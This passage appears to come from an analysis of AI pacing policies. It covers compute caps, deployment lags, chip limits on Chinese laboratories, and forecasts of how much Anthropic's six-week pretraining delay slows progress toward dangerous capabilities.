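Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the runaway process of AI improving AI by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough and would use it to set up a more durable agreement. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a fixed percentage adds most of its time while systems are still fairly weak. Time is more valuable later, when AI is more dangerous and can do more of the safety research.

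Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, favour combining a cap on research compute with a rule that companies may use only older models for research. The cap slows progress immediately, and the rule keeps slowing it as AI does more of the research.

Safety work might gain more from extra computing power than from delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take computing power for safety either from customers or from capability research. In the model, taking it from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing when any capability arrives. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. If the initial risk is 25%, taking computing power from customers early on lowers it to 14%.

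These results depend on how readily computing power turns into safety knowledge, which nobody has measured well. If slow human thought is the main limit on safety research, delay would be worth more than it is in Gan's model. But if companies used the freed chips only to serve customers, the pause would lose what may be its largest benefit, which is more computing power for safety research.

### Chip restrictions on Chinese laboratories

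Chinese laboratories already work under a partial limit on chips. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Some Chinese companies have worked around American export controls by using chips in data centres abroad.

If a Chinese laboratory lost that access, it would probably slow down rather than stop, as the model predicts for a limit on chips. Its staff could keep improving algorithms on the chips they still had.

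But ending this limit could have very different effects from ending a worldwide one. Other companies would be using the chips the laboratory could not. If the limit ended, the laboratory could rent those chips without waiting for a factory to make more, and it could use whatever other laboratories had published in the meantime. A limit on one country's access can therefore leave a large backlog for that country even when the world as a whole has none.

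The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if only the United States paused. Chinese laboratories train some of their models on the output of American models, a method called distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. A pause in the United States would deprive them of newer American models to learn from.

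Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that the American advantage in computing power, about nine to one, matters more than a lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers. On this view, the United States could slow down, keep building data centres and speed up again if China came close. The plan depends on accumulating spare computing capacity, which is the kind of backlog that worries opponents of a pause, and it works only if American companies can use that capacity quickly.

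### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, no security or safety incident prompted the decision.

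Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

Two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks, so the forecast implies that progress continues at about 94% of its normal rate during the delay. This is plausible because only one step has stopped, and Lifland notes that the company is continuing its research and development. Its staff can still test algorithms in smaller runs, prepare data and train existing models further. Existing Claude models can help with all of this. The main loss is that researchers must wait longer for help from a better model.

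A rule that restricts research each time a new model appears has a larger effect. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training. If it did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland forecasts that AI would fully automate that research about two weeks later than otherwise and be able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei recommends a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland forecasts would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

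Gould and Bostock used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise far too small. Even so, these forecasts suggest that a 14-day wait after every model would matter more than a single six-week delay in training.

Catch-up probably accounts for a limited part of the low figure for the training delay. When pretraining begins in January, researchers can include the improvements they found since November, so the new AI model should be better than the one they would have started in November. This recovers some of the lost time. But research itself doesn't need to speed up, because it never slowed much. In the terms of the delay model, the long-term delay is small because *r* is high, and most of the progress that survives is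 made during the six weeks rather than stored until the end.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its chips for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. If Archimedes is right, even an estimate of two to three days may be too high.

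The forecast measures only one possible benefit of the pause, which is how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic also gains six weeks to improve its security before the next model exists and its weights can be stolen. If the company uses the time well, it gets six weeks of preparation and loses a few days of progress. A longer pause might not offer as good a tradeoff, because the most urgent security work might be finished early and some alignment work needs the new model.

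The delay is unlikely to show whether a longer pause would cause a burst. Companies release major models in steps, so a large improvement after January would be normal. A shift of two or three days would be far too small to see in the results.
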